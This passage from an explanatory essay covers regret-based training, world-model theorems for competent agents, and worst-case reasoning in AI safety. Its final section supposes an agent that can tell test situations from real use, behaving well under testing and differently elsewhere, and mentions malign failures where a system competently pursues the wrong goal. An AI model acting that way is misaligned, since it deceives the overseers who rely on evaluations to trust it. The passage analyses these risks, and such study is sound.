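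If the network's expected logarithmic loss exceeds the ideal mixture's by η bits, the approximation adds at most about 0.69η to the total squared error, averaged over tasks weighted by the prior. For a single task with prior weight *w*, the extra error can be of order η/*w*. The ideal mixture's error bound grows only with log(1/*w*), so on rare tasks imperfect training can add far more error than the low prior weight does.

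A designer can protect an important group of tasks by giving it a share λ of the training data. The extra average error within the group is then at most of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the group was before. This seems useful if the designer knows which tasks are important, but regret-based training is meant to find neglected tasks that nobody has listed.

Changing the universal machine can also multiply the effect of approximation. If the change alters the length of each task's shortest program by at most *c* bits, the approximation-error term in Li and Teng's bound grows by a factor of up to 4^*c*, which is about a million for ten bits. For the exact predictor, the same ten bits would add only a small constant to the error bound.

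### What competence implies about an agent's internals

A training criterion can also require an agent to have certain knowledge. Jonathan Richens and co-authors proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that if an agent is competent at every goal in a sufficiently broad class, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of its environment, meaning the probability of each possible next state after each action.

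An agent's choices can reveal such a probability. Suppose an agent will pull a lever 100 times and must first commit to one of two goals, that the door opens at most *k* times or that it opens more than *k* times. An agent that reliably picks the likelier goal will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is small and "at most *k*" when *k* is large. If it switches at around *k* = 70, the door must open on about 70% of pulls. Someone who doesn't know how the door works could learn this by offering the agent the choice with different values of *k*. This works even if the agent sometimes chooses wrongly, as long as it does so only when the two goals are almost equally likely.

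The theorem assumes the agent meets a standard of competence on every goal in the class. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that real agents are much better at some goals than others. It therefore gives a separate guarantee for each transition between states, using only goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition. For example, an agent might have an accurate model of doors and a poor one of stairs. Richens and co-authors report that their method still recovered accurate models from agents that strongly violated the theorem's assumption. Another follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that act randomly or see only part of their environment.

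In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes that an agent has low average regret over a distribution of tasks, and reduces prediction to bets between two outcomes. If one outcome is much more likely and the agent often bets on the other, its regret is high, so low regret limits how often it can make that bet. When the agent sees the full state, its behaviour therefore approximately reveals the transition probabilities. When it doesn't, it must have a memory that distinguishes between histories with different likely futures. If the tasks switch between several regimes, the agent must also keep track of the current one.

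| | Richens and co-authors | Nayebi |
|---|---|---|
| Required performance | competence on every goal in a class | low average regret over a distribution of tasks |
| What the agent must have | a recoverable model of the environment | a predictive model and, if it sees only part of the state, memory |
| Partial observation | covered by a later extension | covered |

Nayebi's assumption is easier to meet and to test, since anyone can estimate an average from a sample of tasks, but the conclusion is weaker for rare tasks. A mouse that always goes to the corner has an average regret of 0.01 if the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the mazes, so it can have low average regret without representing where the cheese is. To do well in every maze, it would have to represent the cheese's location. Both theorems show that an observer could extract the information from an agent's behaviour, but neither shows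 that the agent uses its model when it chooses an action.

### Worst-case reasoning in AI safety

Dennis and colleagues suggest that many of the risks of AI come from systems that act unexpectedly in situations their designers hadn't considered. An average over the situations designers expect gives these cases little or no weight. Abdel Sadek and colleagues emphasise a distinction that Paul Christiano drew in 2018 between benign failures, in which a system becomes incompetent in a new situation, and malign failures, in which it competently pursues the wrong goal. Making a system more capable in unfamiliar situations reduces benign failures but can make malign ones more harmful.

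They also argue that regret-based training should improve as AI does, because a more capable adversary would be better at finding or building the rare situations in which an agent goes wrong. This is plausible for agents in simulated mazes. For real systems, it depends on whether the adversary can build situations realistic enough to stand in for actual use. If an agent could tell these situations from actual use, it might behave well in them and differently elsewhere, and the theorem would give no protection.

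The designer must also be able to reward the right behaviour in the situations the adversary finds. In the mazes, a program can always check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. In unusual real situations, people may not have decided what they want an agent to do, or may be unable to tell whether it has done it. Searching for extreme cases could then train the agent on the cases where the reward is least reliable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a reliable reward.

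Some alignment researchers reason about the worst case even when they aren't training anything, because then they don't have to describe a realistic distribution of future systems. Critics answer that the policy with the best worst case is often unacceptable. Defenders can reply that they want a policy whose worst result is acceptable, which is a much harder standard to meet than having the best worst case available. Any policy that meets this standard is also acceptable on average, since an average is never lower than the minimum.

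For most tasks, no policy can meet such a standard in every environment. Low regret is a more realistic requirement. So is a narrow prohibition, such as never deliberately harming anyone, because an agent might be able to obey it even where it fails at everything else. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a trained system will obey such a prohibition, but the no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out a guarantee.
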